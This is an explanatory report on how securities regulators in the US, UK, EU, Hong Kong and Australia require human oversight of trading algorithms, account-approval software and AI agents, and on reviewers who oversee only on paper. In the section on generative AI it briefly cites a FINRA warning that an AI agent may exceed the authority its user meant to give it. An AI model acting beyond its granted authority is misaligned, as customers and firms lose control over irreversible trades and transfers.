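# Human oversight of automated decisions in securities firms, and named officers who oversee only on paper

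## Which decisions do securities firms automate, and who is named as responsible?

Securities firms, which include brokers, market makers, fund managers and investment advisers, trade shares, bonds, funds and derivatives for clients or on their own account. Software now does much of what their employees once did by hand, from routing an order to deciding whether a new customer may trade options. Some of this software follows fixed rules that a programmer wrote, some relies on statistical models trained on past data, and the newest uses the large language models behind chatbots.

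Regulators in the United States, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Australia require a firm to supervise its automated systems as it supervises its staff, and to designate individuals who are responsible for the business those systems carry out. Their titles differ from country to country, so this report calls them all *named officers*.

### Five kinds of automated decision

What a person can do about an automated decision depends mostly on how fast it takes effect and whether anyone can undo it.

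Of the decisions that securities firms automate, placing orders is the fastest. Suppose a pension fund asks its broker to buy 500,000 shares. An execution algorithm splits the order into thousands of small ones and sends them to exchanges through the day, choosing the time, size and price of each. A small order can leave in less than a millisecond, before a person could read it. The firm can still cancel an unfilled order, but an executed trade normally stands, because exchanges cancel trades at clearly wrong prices only under narrow rules. People therefore set limits before the algorithm runs. In *Key Challenges and Regulatory Considerations*, part of a 2020 report on AI by the US broker regulator FINRA, some firms exploring machine learning for trading described caps on the amount of an order. Once the algorithm is running, people can use a kill function, which immediately stops it and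 cancels its outstanding orders. ASIC, the Australian securities regulator, proposed in 2025 to make kill functions compulsory for firms that trade on the markets it regulates.

Software approves accounts in seconds, though market conditions don't require that speed. A customer applies through a phone app to trade options, contracts on which a buyer can lose everything they paid and a seller can lose far more than they received. The software compares the customer's stated income, experience and aims with the firm's criteria, then approves or refuses the application. The firm can restrict the account the next morning, but it cannot reverse losses the customer ran up overnight. It could instead have held the application for a day until someone read it, though the wait would have made the customer impatient.

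There is usually more time to catch a bad portfolio recommendation. A robo-adviser (an automated investment adviser) asks a saver about her income, plans and tolerance for losses, and proposes a mix of share and bond funds within minutes. She can decline before any money moves. If she buys, she can sell the funds later, but selling won't recover any fall in price, dealing costs or tax. A poor mix causes harm over months or years, so a reviewer has a fair chance of finding the fault while the harm is still small. However, the same fault affects every customer who gave similar answers.

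Surveillance software searches a firm's own trading records for misconduct. For example, a trader might place large sell orders to push the price down, buy at the lower price, and then cancel the orders. When the software raises an alert, a second program scores it and either passes it to an analyst or closes it as a probable false alarm. Firms sort money-laundering alerts in much the same way. IOSCO's *Artificial Intelligence in Capital Markets* (2025) reports that, according to regulators, firms use AI to rank suspicious activity for investigators. Nobody has to check the sorting as it happens, because an analyst can reopen a closed alert a week later if the firm has kept the record. But nobody has a reason to reopen one. A bad order shows up in the day's losses, while a wrongly closed alert sits unread among thousands of rightly closed ones and the trader continues the misconduct.

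Generative AI, which produces text or code on request, adds a fifth kind. An assistant program drafts a reply to a customer who wants to know why her fund has fallen. If an adviser must read the draft and send it, a mistake in it does no harm before it is sent. Afterwards, the firm can correct the message but cannot unsend it. An AI agent is given a goal, plans a series of steps and carries them out through other systems. For example, it might read the customer's email, look up her holdings, fill in a transfer form and submit it. Each step may take seconds, and one run can mix reversible and irreversible steps. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a post for FINRA, Ruppert lists agents that US brokers are beginning to explore, including some that monitor trading alerts and some that execute trades. He warns that an agent may exceed the authority its user meant to give it, and that a long chain of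 steps can be hard to trace afterwards. In The Standard's *SFC to offer additional guidance on agentic AI adoption* (2026), Julia Leung, chief executive of Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC), says that errors compound from step to step, but she considers human review of every intermediate step unrealistic.

### Four levels of human involvement

A firm can connect the same software to its staff in quite different ways. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) set out terms for these arrangements on 25 May 2026 in its *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets*. The toolkit, which IOSCO wrote for regulators to use when they examine firms, is not binding (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). A law firm's summary on Mondaq gives the toolkit's four levels, and the options application can illustrate each one.

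At the first level, human-in-control, the system cannot act on its own output. An employee reads the application and sees a risk score from the software, which she may use or ignore. She then opens the account or refuses it herself.

Human-in-the-loop means that the system acts on an output only if a person approves it. For example, the software may reach the result "approve for basic options trading" and place it in a queue. The account opens only when a reviewer accepts the result, so if she is away and nobody covers for her, the application waits.

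Under the third arrangement, human-on-the-loop, the system acts unless a person stops it. The software lists the accounts it will open at four o'clock, and the reviewer can remove any of them. If she is on holiday, every account on the list opens.

At the last level, human-out-of-the-loop, the software opens the account seconds after the customer presses the button, and no employee reviews or approves the decision first. People may still have chosen the criteria, and they may study the results a month later.

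All four cases could use the same model. One system can also have different levels of oversight for different decisions. For example, a broker could let its software open cash accounts unattended but hold every options application for a reviewer. In final guidance on AI published in October 2026, the Financial Stability Board, which sets standards for financial regulators worldwide, asked firms to set risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*.

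The speed of a decision limits which levels of oversight are possible. No one can be in the loop for a single order that leaves in under a millisecond, though a trader can approve the pension fund's whole instruction before the algorithm starts to split it. The levels describe only whose action or inaction lets the output through, not how carefully the reviewer checked it. A reviewer in the loop who accepts everything produces the same accounts as a system with no reviewer, but later. IOSCO warns that overseers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it.

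### How much firms have automated

Securities firms automated order placement first, and have automated it more than any other decision. ASIC estimated in 2025 that algorithms accounted for about 85% of trading in Australian listed shares and 94% in futures on the country's main share index, but only 46% in three-year Treasury bond futures. Most of this trading doesn't use language models.

Figures for AI need more care because the surveys measure different things. In 2024 IOSCO asked 30 regulators and self-regulatory bodies which uses of AI they saw, or expected soon, among firms in their markets. Communication with clients was named by 66.7%, algorithmic trading by 63.3%, robo-advice and asset management by 60%, and surveillance and fraud detection by 53.3%. A separate survey that year drew 184 responses, largely from the industry, of which only 7.6% reported AI in algorithmic trading or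 market making and 6.5% in robo-advice. The two results are compatible because a regulator can name a use if it knows of a single firm. The second survey is the better guide to how common each use was, and its most common answer was internal productivity, at 30.4%.

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published more recent figures for the United Kingdom on 26 October 2026, in their fourth survey of AI in finance. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 86% of 196 firms used AI, compared with 75% in 2024. About 80% had deployed agents, but only 2% gave any agent broad autonomy, and most agents recommended actions for people to decide on and carry out. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% expected agents to execute trades, start payments or approve customer outcomes. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services*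 (2026) cautions that the figures on agents rest on 105 full responses, that the mix of respondents changed between surveys, and that the results describe only the firms that took part. The survey also covers financial services generally, so its figures are not specific to securities firms.

In July and August 2026, Hong Kong's SFC surveyed 20 large financial institutions with 78 affiliated companies that hold its licences. It found 30% using AI agents and another 25% running pilots, some of them in trading-related work, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* (2026). If the percentages refer to the 20 institutions, six were using agents and five were piloting them. Zhou (2026), in *GenAI adoption in HK finance hits 90pc*, describes a wider study of the city's financial sector between January and July, which found that 13% had implemented agents and 56% planned to. The SFC's choice of large institutions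 may explain much of the gap.

For now, AI agents mostly make proposals that people then approve or reject. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater all forbid AI to decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report. Oversight therefore depends heavily on the people who approve the proposals and on the officers above them.

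### Who the named officers are

In the United States, FINRA's Rule 3110 requires a broker-dealer (a firm that trades for customers, for itself or for both) to maintain a system of supervision and to assign each type of business to a registered principal, someone who has passed a qualifying exam to supervise it. FINRA pointed out in 2020 that the rule applies whatever technology the firm uses. Under Rule 3130, the chief executive must certify every year that the firm has processes for writing, testing and revising its supervisory procedures, and that the chief executive has discussed those processes with the chief compliance officer. The certificate need not mention any particular algorithm.

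In Britain, the FCA approves individuals for defined senior roles, and a written statement of responsibilities records which parts of the firm each person answers for. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those parts, the FCA can take action against a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the regulator said it expects senior managers to be personally accountable for AI systems. The regulator also found that some firms had added governance only after they had started using a system.

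A licensed corporation in Hong Kong needs at least two responsible officers for each regulated activity, such as dealing in securities or advising on them. The Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) approves each officer, whose job is to supervise the activity directly.

In Australia, a firm nominates responsible managers to satisfy ASIC that it has the knowledge and skills its licence requires. It chooses them from the people who make significant day-to-day decisions about its financial services. The duties under the licence rest on the firm, so a responsible manager serves mainly as evidence of the firm's competence, unlike a British senior manager, who is personally accountable for part of the business.

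Most of these designations cover a line of business or a function, so a new trading algorithm or account-approval model usually becomes the responsibility of the officer already named for that area. That officer may have had no part in choosing it.

### Reviewing, understanding and answering

Supervising an automated system involves three jobs: reviewing individual decisions, understanding how the system reaches them, and answering to the regulator for the results. The founder of a small trading firm may do all three, but at a large broker they are often divided among three people who seldom meet.

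For an options application, the person who reviews the decision, the person who understands the model and the person responsible can be three different people. A principal in the operations department accepts or rejects the software's recommendations. A data scientist knows why the model gives a retired teacher with one year's experience a particular score. The executive responsible for account opening has seen neither the application nor the code, and relies on a monthly report of how many applications came in and how long they took.

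In the US, anyone who designs or significantly modifies an algorithmic trading strategy must register with FINRA, but registering does not make that person the supervisor. FINRA suggested in 2020 that firms form a governance group of business, technology, compliance, legal and risk staff to combine their knowledge.

The person who understands the system often does not work at the firm. Outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that UK firms rate as most important, according to Lewis Silkin. 凤凰网 reports from the same survey that only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of their third-party systems, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own security assurances. Firms were describing themselves, so their true level of understanding may well be lower. In such a firm, the reviewer and the accountable officer may have no colleague who can explain the system to them.

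In a speech on 30 October 2026, SFC chairman Kelvin Wong argued that a firm can delegate tasks but cannot contract out responsibility, according to *首份AI应用调查，香港证监会划四大监管重点，AI不能替人背锅* (2026), a report in the mainland Chinese newspaper 证券时报. He said employees need not all be AI experts, but they should be able to question an output and know when not to rely on AI alone. This expectation applies to reviewers, while the rules vary on how much the accountable officer must know.

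This division of labour is normal, since no executive reads every file, but it allows each person to appear to supervise while nobody does. The principal accepts 300 applications in an afternoon, trusting that the data scientist tested the model. The data scientist assumes that the principal would notice a bad approval. The executive signs because the report shows a principal's name beside each account. This is *nominal compliance*, in which the firm meets the formal terms of a rule, with a name, a signature and a dated record, but without the supervision the rule is meant to secure. Nobody need lie for this to happen, since every entry in the record may be accurate and every signature genuine.

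## What does the law require a human overseer to do?

Whether a principal breaks a rule by accepting 300 software recommendations in an afternoon depends on what the rule requires of her. US securities rules require a firm to have a sound system of supervision but largely let it decide what a person does with a machine's output. Hong Kong's regulator has set a specific task for people who review generative AI. European law describes an overseer's abilities in more detail than either, but it covers few of the systems that securities firms run.

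### FINRA Rule 3110

Rule 3110 requires a broker-dealer to maintain a supervisory system "reasonably designed to achieve compliance" with securities law and FINRA's rules. Because this standard concerns the system's design, neither one bad trade nor a year without any is enough to show whether the firm met it. FINRA's *3110. Supervision* also requires the firm to write down its procedures and enforce them, so a firm with a good manual that nobody follows violates the rule.

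Most of the rule is about people supervising other people. A firm must assign every registered employee to a supervisor, but it doesn't have to assign an algorithm to one. Software comes under the rule indirectly, through the principal designated for the type of business the software carries out.

The firm's procedures must provide for a registered principal to review all its securities transactions and to record that review in writing, but the firm may concentrate detailed review on the areas with the most violations and the greatest risk of them. For the pension fund's 500,000 shares, the principal could look only at the orders that a program flags, such as those far from the market price, instead of studying each of the thousands of small orders. Because her review then depends on how well the program flags orders, the rule also requires the risk-based system to be reasonably designed.

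The rule is more specific about what counts as a review of letters, emails and internal messages. The record must identify the reviewer, the message, the date and any action the firm took on a significant problem. FINRA adds that "merely opening a communication is not sufficient review," but the rule has no equivalent sentence for trades or new accounts. Even for communications, a principal who opens a message and skims it for two seconds could still produce a complete record.

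A principal may delegate parts of the message review to unregistered staff, but she remains responsible for it and must take reasonable steps to ensure they do it properly. The firm must also amend its written procedures promptly when its supervisory system changes. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Fined for Self-Supervision by Firm Principals* describes a firm that had moved to automated trade reviews while its procedures still referred to manual ones. The procedures did not identify who was responsible for the reviews, and principals could approve their own trading for customer accounts. The firm settled with FINRA for a censure and a $10,000 penalty.

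### What FINRA and the SEC have added for AI

FINRA has so far applied Rule 3110 to AI without adding to it. In *Regulatory Notice 24-09* (2024), it reminded firms that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool, including AI features in products bought from a supplier. It told firms to evaluate such tools before deploying them. If a firm uses generative AI for supervision, for instance to review employees' emails, its procedures "should address" matters such as the model's reliability and accuracy. The notice creates no new requirements or new interpretations of existing ones.

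FINRA published its annual oversight report for 2026 on 9 December 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The report's AI chapter, FINRA's *GenAI*, contains more practical detail but uses weaker language. Procedures for AI used in supervision now "may consider" accuracy and reliability. Firms "may want to consider" keeping logs of prompts and outputs, recording the model version used, and having people regularly check outputs for errors and bias. For AI agents, firms might consider where to put a human in the loop. The chapter leaves that choice to the firm and does not describe what the human should do.

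Lawyers have read the report as more demanding than this. DLA Piper's *FINRA flags generative AI risks and governance expectations* (2025) says that FINRA expects firms to modify their written procedures as necessary when their use of technology changes. The two readings are compatible because Rule 3110 already requires a firm to update its procedures when its supervision changes. The rule, rather than the report, therefore requires a firm to rewrite its procedures if it lets an AI tool screen employees' emails.

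Ruppert explains in his 2026 post on agents why the existing approach may not transfer easily to them. Agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees and may lack the transparency and predictability that traditional supervision assumes. An agent may carry out an instruction to sell a customer's entire pension that a new clerk would probably question. Yet the post sets no minimum level of oversight. It describes trade-execution agents as working under "varying levels of human oversight" and process-automation agents as working with minimal human intervention, and it carries the same disclaimer about new requirements as the 2024 notice.

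FINRA's chief information officer, Steve Randich, took the same position at Bloomberg's AI in Finance Summit in New York. According to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*, he said that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI". He wanted firms to have accountable people looking at the results, models and processes, and to keep humans in the loop "where appropriate".

FINRA Rule 2210 already requires a principal to approve most retail communications before the firm uses them. A retail communication is a written message sent to more than 25 retail customers within 30 days, so an AI-drafted message can become one when the firm sends it to a 26th within that period.

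In July 2026 FINRA proposed to remove this general requirement. Under its *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026), each firm would decide which categories of retail communication need a principal's advance approval. The firm would weigh factors such as the product's complexity, whether the message recommends an investment, and the qualifications of whoever prepared it. For AI-generated messages, it could also consider the qualifications of the people who supervise or validate the tool. Where nobody reviews messages beforehand, the firm would have to train its staff in the procedures and check that they follow them. Retail research reports would still need advance approval, according to Mondaq's *FINRA Seeks To Modernize Rule 2210*.

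FINRA gives the speed and volume of AI-generated text as one reason for the change. It also says that generative AI tools can be part of a reasonably designed supervisory system if the firm has vetted, tested and monitored them. One model could then draft a message and another could check it, with a principal responsible for the arrangement but not for reading the message. In *Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14*, a personal submission, the model-risk practitioner Gupta argues that once a model drafts ten thousand communications, reviewing any one of them "is theater". He wants firms to demonstrate control over the system that produces the messages. His criticism is fair if a reviewer reads one message and infers that the rest are sound, but she could use a well-chosen sample to estimate how often the model goes wrong. Comments closed on 11 September 2026, and FINRA would need approval from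 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to change the rule.

The SEC oversees FINRA and regulates investment advisers, including robo-advisers, which Rule 3110 does not cover. In July 2023 it proposed a rule on predictive data analytics, meaning software that predicts or steers investors' behaviour. The rule would have required brokers and advisers to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in such software, for example if an app nudged customers towards frequent trades that earned the firm more money. It would not have defined adequate human review, and the SEC withdrew it in June 2025.

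The SEC's examination priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, published on 23 October 2026, include whether firms' use of AI fits their fiduciary, compliance and supervisory frameworks. Examiners will also check whether algorithms produce advice consistent with investors' profiles, and how firms supervise their use of AI in fraud detection. The underlying legal standards have not changed, according to National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities*.

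### Hong Kong's check for factual accuracy

The SFC went further than FINRA in a circular of 12 November 2024 on generative AI language models. It treats using a language model to give clients investment recommendations, advice or research as high-risk, and expects a human in the loop to check the output for factual accuracy before it reaches the client. For these uses, the firm should also validate the model, test whether rewording a prompt changes the answer, and tell clients that they are dealing with AI.

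This gives the reviewer a definite job. Suppose an assistant program writes that a bond fund charges 0.4% a year and has never lost money. The reviewer must find the fund's documents and check both claims, which takes some effort but has a clear answer. She might still approve a true statement about a fund that is far too risky for the client. Other Hong Kong rules require recommendations to suit the client, and the accuracy check doesn't replace that duty.

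The circular covers only language models, so the human-in-the-loop requirement does not apply to conventional trading algorithms or statistical models that score account applications. The requirement also suits a single answer better than a long chain of actions because, as Julia Leung acknowledged in 2026, nobody can realistically review every intermediate step an agent takes.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

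The European Union's AI Act contains a much fuller description of oversight. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. An overseer must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
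- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

How much human oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. Article 26 separately requires the firm that uses the system to choose competent overseers.

Under this list, loan software would have to give the reviewer some way to learn what an applicant's score measures and where it tends to be wrong, and the screen would have to let her refuse. Showing her only a score of 640 and a green button would not be enough. Article 14 does not, however, set a share of bad decisions that she must catch.

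Few securities firms will have to apply Article 14 to their main business. Annex III to the Act lists the high-risk uses, which do not include algorithmic trading, robo-advice or the detection of market abuse. The list also excludes software for detecting financial fraud. It does include software that assesses an individual's creditworthiness, which could cover a broker's decision to lend a customer money to buy shares. It also includes systems that screen job applicants or monitor and evaluate employees, which might extend to surveillance software if a firm uses it to judge its traders' conduct. Trading algorithms fall instead under RTS 6, the EU technical standard on algorithmic trading, which has its own schedule of reviews.

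The duties for these listed uses do not apply yet either. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, the date is now 2 August 2028.

### Data protection law and token involvement

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can apply when a broker freezes a customer's account or refuses her a loan. It protects individuals, so it has little bearing on how an algorithm splits a pension fund's order. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws, but when the exception is a contract or consent, the customer can still ask for a person to intervene and can contest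 the result.

Baum and Laux (2026) point out in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that many readers take Article 22 to require a human in the loop. The article also gives firms a reason to add a token reviewer, because if a person takes part in the decision, the firm can argue that it was not solely automated and that the restrictions don't apply. EU data protection authorities tried to prevent this in 2018 with guidance requiring a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision.

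The EU's Court of Justice has also looked beyond the formal role of a human. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated how likely people were to repay their debts and sold the scores to lenders. In December 2023 the court held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to contract with the person. Article 22 can therefore cover the score even if someone at the lender makes the final decision. The same reasoning could affect a broker that buys credit scores and has a clerk who nearly always follows them.

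In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the role of internal reviewers in cases brought by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud and argued that its employees had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court did not, because Uber had failed to show that the review was much more than a symbolic act. Having reviewers was not enough without evidence of what they had contributed.

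The United Kingdom has since put a similar idea into legislation. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. The Act does not specify how long a reviewer must spend on a case or how often they must disagree with the software. It also relaxes the restrictions on most automated decisions that don't use sensitive data such as health records, provided that the firm tells people about the decision and lets them contest it and obtain human intervention.

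### Presence, ability and influence

These laws use three different standards for a person's role, and a firm can meet one without meeting the others.

| Standard | What the firm must show | Closest legal example |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | A person took part in the decision | GDPR Article 22, read literally |
| Ability to intervene | A person could understand the output and change or stop it | AI Act Article 14 |
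| Influence | A person's judgement affected the outcome, or would have if the output had been wrong | The Amsterdam ruling on Uber; the UK test |

Baum and Laux explain the gap between presence and ability by asking what would happen without the person. Her involvement is *constitutive* if the system could not produce a decision without her, as with the reviewer in the loop in the options example. It is *corrective* if the system would produce decisions anyway but she can change or prevent them, as with the reviewer on the loop.

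A required approval step guarantees only that a person is present. If the reviewer's screen shows the software's recommendation but none of the customer's answers, and she needs a manager's permission to refuse, she has no sound basis for rejecting any of the 300 accounts, even though each one depends on her click. Baum and Laux count a person as an overseer only if she is systematically prepared to monitor the system consciously and is in a position to intervene and so substantially reduce its risks. They conclude that having to click "approve" does not by itself make someone an overseer. They acknowledge that nobody has settled how large a reduction in risk counts as substantial.

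The ability to intervene also does not guarantee influence. A trader may have a working kill function and the authority to use it, but spend the day watching another screen. Another trader may never use hers and still be doing her job well, because she watches closely and would have stopped a faulty algorithm if one had appeared. A count of overrides therefore cannot by itself distinguish a careful reviewer from an idle one.

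A person can also influence outcomes in advance. An officer who caps the size of an algorithm's orders affects thousands of trades that she never sees. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory involvement and distinguish it from ordinary design because the person can inspect the results and revise the limits. It is often the only practical way to control very fast systems, though it cannot stop an individual order that is within the limits but still wrong.

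How independently a reviewer can think also matters. Some reviewers use a system's output as one piece of evidence, while others come to rely on it for their whole understanding of the case. An analyst who reads a trader's orders before looking at the alert score can form her own view. If she has read only the software's summaries for three years, she may have learned to suspect whatever the software flags. Baum and Laux warn that such dependence weakens the separate judgement that oversight relies on.

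Their paper makes a conceptual argument and does not measure how well reviewers perform. It treats Article 22 as a test of whether a human is present and Article 14 as a test of whether the oversight is effective. That contrast fits the GDPR's wording better than its application, since the Amsterdam court did examine what Uber's reviewers had contributed. The distinction is still useful for reading Rule 3110, which doesn't name any of the three standards. An examiner could argue that an approval step that never affects an outcome is not reasonably designed to achieve compliance. The firm could reply that a qualified principal reviewed every application and recorded each review, and the rule's text does not settle which of them is right.

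One person may have to approve or block individual decisions and also oversee the process. Baum and Laux accept this but see a conflict, because someone who helps to run a process is badly placed to criticise it. They suggest that a second, independent person examine the pattern of decisions, and that the system show the reviewer where her judgement differs from an independent benchmark. Rule 3110 similarly prohibits supervisors from supervising their own activities. If a firm is too small to comply, FINRA allows it to document why and explain how its arrangements still meet the general standard.

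## How often must a person review an automated system, and how closely?

Securities rules often specify when a review must happen, but few describe what the reviewer must do. At one extreme, a person must approve every decision before it takes effect. Other rules require monitoring throughout the trading day, a review whenever the system changes, or a review once a year. Some set no interval and let the firm choose one based on the risk.

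### Approval of every decision

Under FINRA Rule 2360, a US broker may not accept a customer's first options order until a qualified principal has approved the account in writing. The firm must use due diligence to learn the essential facts about the customer, such as income, net worth, investment aims and experience. The rule applies whether customers choose their own trades or take a broker's advice.

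The rule sets no minimum time for the decision and no method for weighing the facts. A principal who accepts 300 applications in four hours has an average of 48 seconds for each. That is enough time to notice that a student has claimed 20 years of trading experience, but hardly enough to call him about it. Robinhood, a US trading app, relied on software to make these approvals with little oversight from its principals, and FINRA penalised it in 2021.

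Canada has taken a similar approach to online investment advice. The Canadian Securities Administrators, the umbrella body for the provincial regulators, explained in Staff Notice 31-342 (2015) that the usual rules for portfolio managers also apply to online advisers. Software may collect a saver's answers and propose a portfolio, but a registered adviser remains responsible for deciding whether it suits her. The adviser need not speak to every client. But if a saver says she cannot afford any loss and also asks for the highest possible return, the adviser should contact her to resolve the contradiction.

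This gives the Canadian adviser a clearer task than the options principal, because the notice identifies a situation in which reading the form is not enough. He still has to decide which answers conflict. Canadian rules also address the problem of one-off approvals going out of date. Since the end of 2021, a firm that manages a client's account at its own discretion has had to review the client's personal and financial information at least once every 12 months.

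### Monitoring while the system runs

Nobody can approve each order from a fast trading algorithm, so the EU requires people to watch the algorithm as it trades. Article 16 of RTS 6 requires this monitoring whenever a firm is sending orders to trading venues. It covers the firm's own algorithmic trading and any algorithmic trading by clients under the firm's trading code.

The trader in charge of an algorithm must monitor it, and so must the firm's risk management function or an independent risk control function. The independent monitors may work for an outside company, but they must not report to the trader, and they must be able to hold the trader to account. A trader who earns a bonus from an algorithm therefore cannot be the only person deciding whether to stop it.

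Article 16 also requires the monitoring system to generate an alert within five seconds of the relevant event. An algorithm that sends 200 orders a second could send 1,000 in that time, so the alert can limit the damage but not prevent it. Other controls, such as caps on order size, have to work before the orders are sent.

The five-second limit applies to how quickly the software raises an alert. Staff must respond "in a timely manner", and the firm must have a process for taking remedial action as soon as possible after an alert. A firm whose system raises an alert in four seconds has met the five-second limit even if the trader takes ten minutes to look at it. A regulator could argue that ten minutes was too slow, but it would have to base that argument on the circumstances.

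RTS 6 allows more time for detecting market manipulation, which often shows up only as a pattern across many orders. The firm's surveillance system must be able to produce usable alerts by the start of the next trading day, or by the end of that day if the process involves manual work. This deadline, too, applies only to producing the alert, and the firm's own procedures determine how thoroughly an analyst investigates it.

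### Australia's dispute over real-time monitoring

Australia considered a similar duty in August 2025, when ASIC (2025) published Consultation Paper 386, which proposed changes to its rules for firms that trade on Australian securities and futures markets. *Keeping up with the times*, by the law firm Ashurst, described them as the most significant changes to those rules on electronic trading since 2012. Many of the proposals would turn ASIC's existing guidance into binding rules.

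The guidance already expected firms to monitor all their trading "in real time, or close to real time". ASIC's draft rule dropped "or close to real time" and would have required firms to have monitoring systems that let them identify, in real time, any order message that might interfere with the efficiency and integrity of a market. Firms would also have needed to be able to identify signs of false or misleading trading, though not necessarily in real time. They would have had to keep records of the messages they identified, and of their response to them, for seven years.

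Unlike RTS 6, the draft did not say who should do the monitoring. It required a system that "enables" the firm to spot harmful messages, so a firm could have met this requirement with a capable system and one inattentive employee watching it. ASIC said separately that it would still expect firms to have enough qualified and experienced people to comply.

AFMA (2025), which represents firms in Australia's wholesale financial markets, objected that leading suppliers did not offer real-time monitoring for the futures market, or even for the securities market. It asked ASIC at least to allow for unavoidable delays. The Law Council of Australia's *Consultation Paper 386—Proposed amendments to the ASIC market integrity rules* (2025) listed real-time monitoring first among its main concerns and warned that some proposals could increase compliance burdens and have unintended effects on the market.

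FIA's *Proposed Amendments to the ASIC Market Integrity Rules* (2025), a submission from the futures industry's trade association, supported ASIC's general aim and asked it to follow European standards, particularly RTS 6, as closely as possible. Firms would still have had to monitor in real time, because RTS 6 requires it, but the change might have settled the argument about delay. RTS 6 requires alerts within five seconds, while ASIC's draft gave Australian firms no figure to build to or to give their suppliers.

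The industry also questioned how fast people should act. Existing Australian rules require controls that can immediately halt automated order processing, and ASIC proposed extending them so a firm could stop one algorithm without shutting down its whole trading system. AFMA agreed that firms should build an immediate stop into algorithms they develop themselves, but asked ASIC to replace "immediate" with "promptly and without delay". AFMA said a trader may need a moment to tell whether an algorithm has gone wrong or is following a fast market.

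This objection has some force, especially for algorithms that run on a client's own computers. The broker cannot switch those off, so it can only disconnect the client. That may cancel every order the client has in the market, including orders from other algorithms and orders its staff entered by hand. Disconnecting a large fund by mistake could itself disturb the market. But "promptly" lets a hesitant trader wait longer, and a faulty algorithm keeps trading while she decides.

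ASIC had planned to make the new rules by 31 March 2026, but published the amended rules, with its response to 16 submissions, on 24 September 2026. Hall & Wilcox's *Financial Services in Focus* (2026) reports that the changes take effect in 2028 and require firms to test, monitor and govern their trading systems and algorithms, but it gives no time limit for an alert. ASIC also consulted until 5 November 2026 on updated guidance. Firms will need that guidance to know how much delay ASIC will tolerate.

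### Review when the system changes

A trading algorithm that works well can fail after a programmer changes it. RTS 6 therefore requires a person designated by senior management to authorise a new algorithm, or a substantial update to an existing one, before the firm uses it. Article 11 also requires a designated person to review any material change to the live trading environment beforehand. The depth of that review must be proportionate to the size of the change.

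The firm must also have procedures for telling the traders in charge of the algorithm, the compliance staff and the risk staff about any change in what its systems do. A trader monitoring an algorithm may stop it unnecessarily if she hasn't been told that it now trades twice as often. Worse, if she knows only that some change was coming, she may assume that a fault is part of it.

ASIC's draft similarly required a suitably qualified and experienced person to review a material change to a trading system before the firm made it. The reviewer would assess the firm's controls, read its policies and design documents, and test the controls that the change affected. A separate draft rule required the firm to take reasonable steps to test an algorithm before first using it and before any material change to it.

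These duties apply only if somebody classifies a change as material. AFMA noted that ASIC's draft definition was little help because it referred readers to a rule on what to do before making a material change. As examples of material changes, AFMA proposed a new method for choosing orders, an extension to another country and the removal of a control. It said day-to-day releases of a trading strategy could be immaterial, as could adding new instruments of a type and in a region the firm had already approved.

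This distinction is necessary because a full review of every small edit would leave reviewers little time for the edits that matter. However, small changes add up. Suppose a team adjusts an algorithm's pricing slightly every day for three months and correctly classifies each adjustment as immaterial. The algorithm may then behave quite differently from the one the firm tested. A firm could catch this by comparing each new version with the last one it reviewed instead of with the previous day's version.

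Machine learning makes the trigger even less reliable. In its consultation paper, ASIC pointed out that traditional algorithms follow preset instructions, whereas some AI-driven ones adapt their strategies in real time and may change in unforeseen ways as they process more data. These changes can happen without a software release, so there may be no change request to review. ASIC's answer was thorough testing before use and continuous monitoring afterwards. In 2025, India's securities regulator, SEBI, proposed continuous monitoring of AI models for much the same reason.

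### The annual review

Several regulators require firms to review a whole system at least once a year. The most detailed of these rules is Article 9 of the EU's RTS 6. Each year a firm must review, evaluate and validate its algorithms, its arrangements for approving them and holding people accountable for them, and its business continuity plans. It must also assess its overall compliance with the EU's algorithmic trading requirements.

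The risk management function writes a validation report with help from staff who have the necessary technical knowledge, and it tells the compliance staff about any deficiencies. If the firm has an internal audit function, that function then checks the report. Senior management approves it, and the firm must fix the deficiencies. The regulation doesn't specify how many hours any of this should take or how many past trades anyone should examine.

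The annual assessment includes one exact requirement for capacity. The firm must check that its systems can cope with twice the highest number of messages they sent and received in the previous six months, and must run a similar test with twice its highest trading volume. If the busiest period in those six months produced 3 million messages, the system must handle 6 million. An examiner can check this figure easily, but it measures only the system's capacity, not whether anyone understood its decisions.

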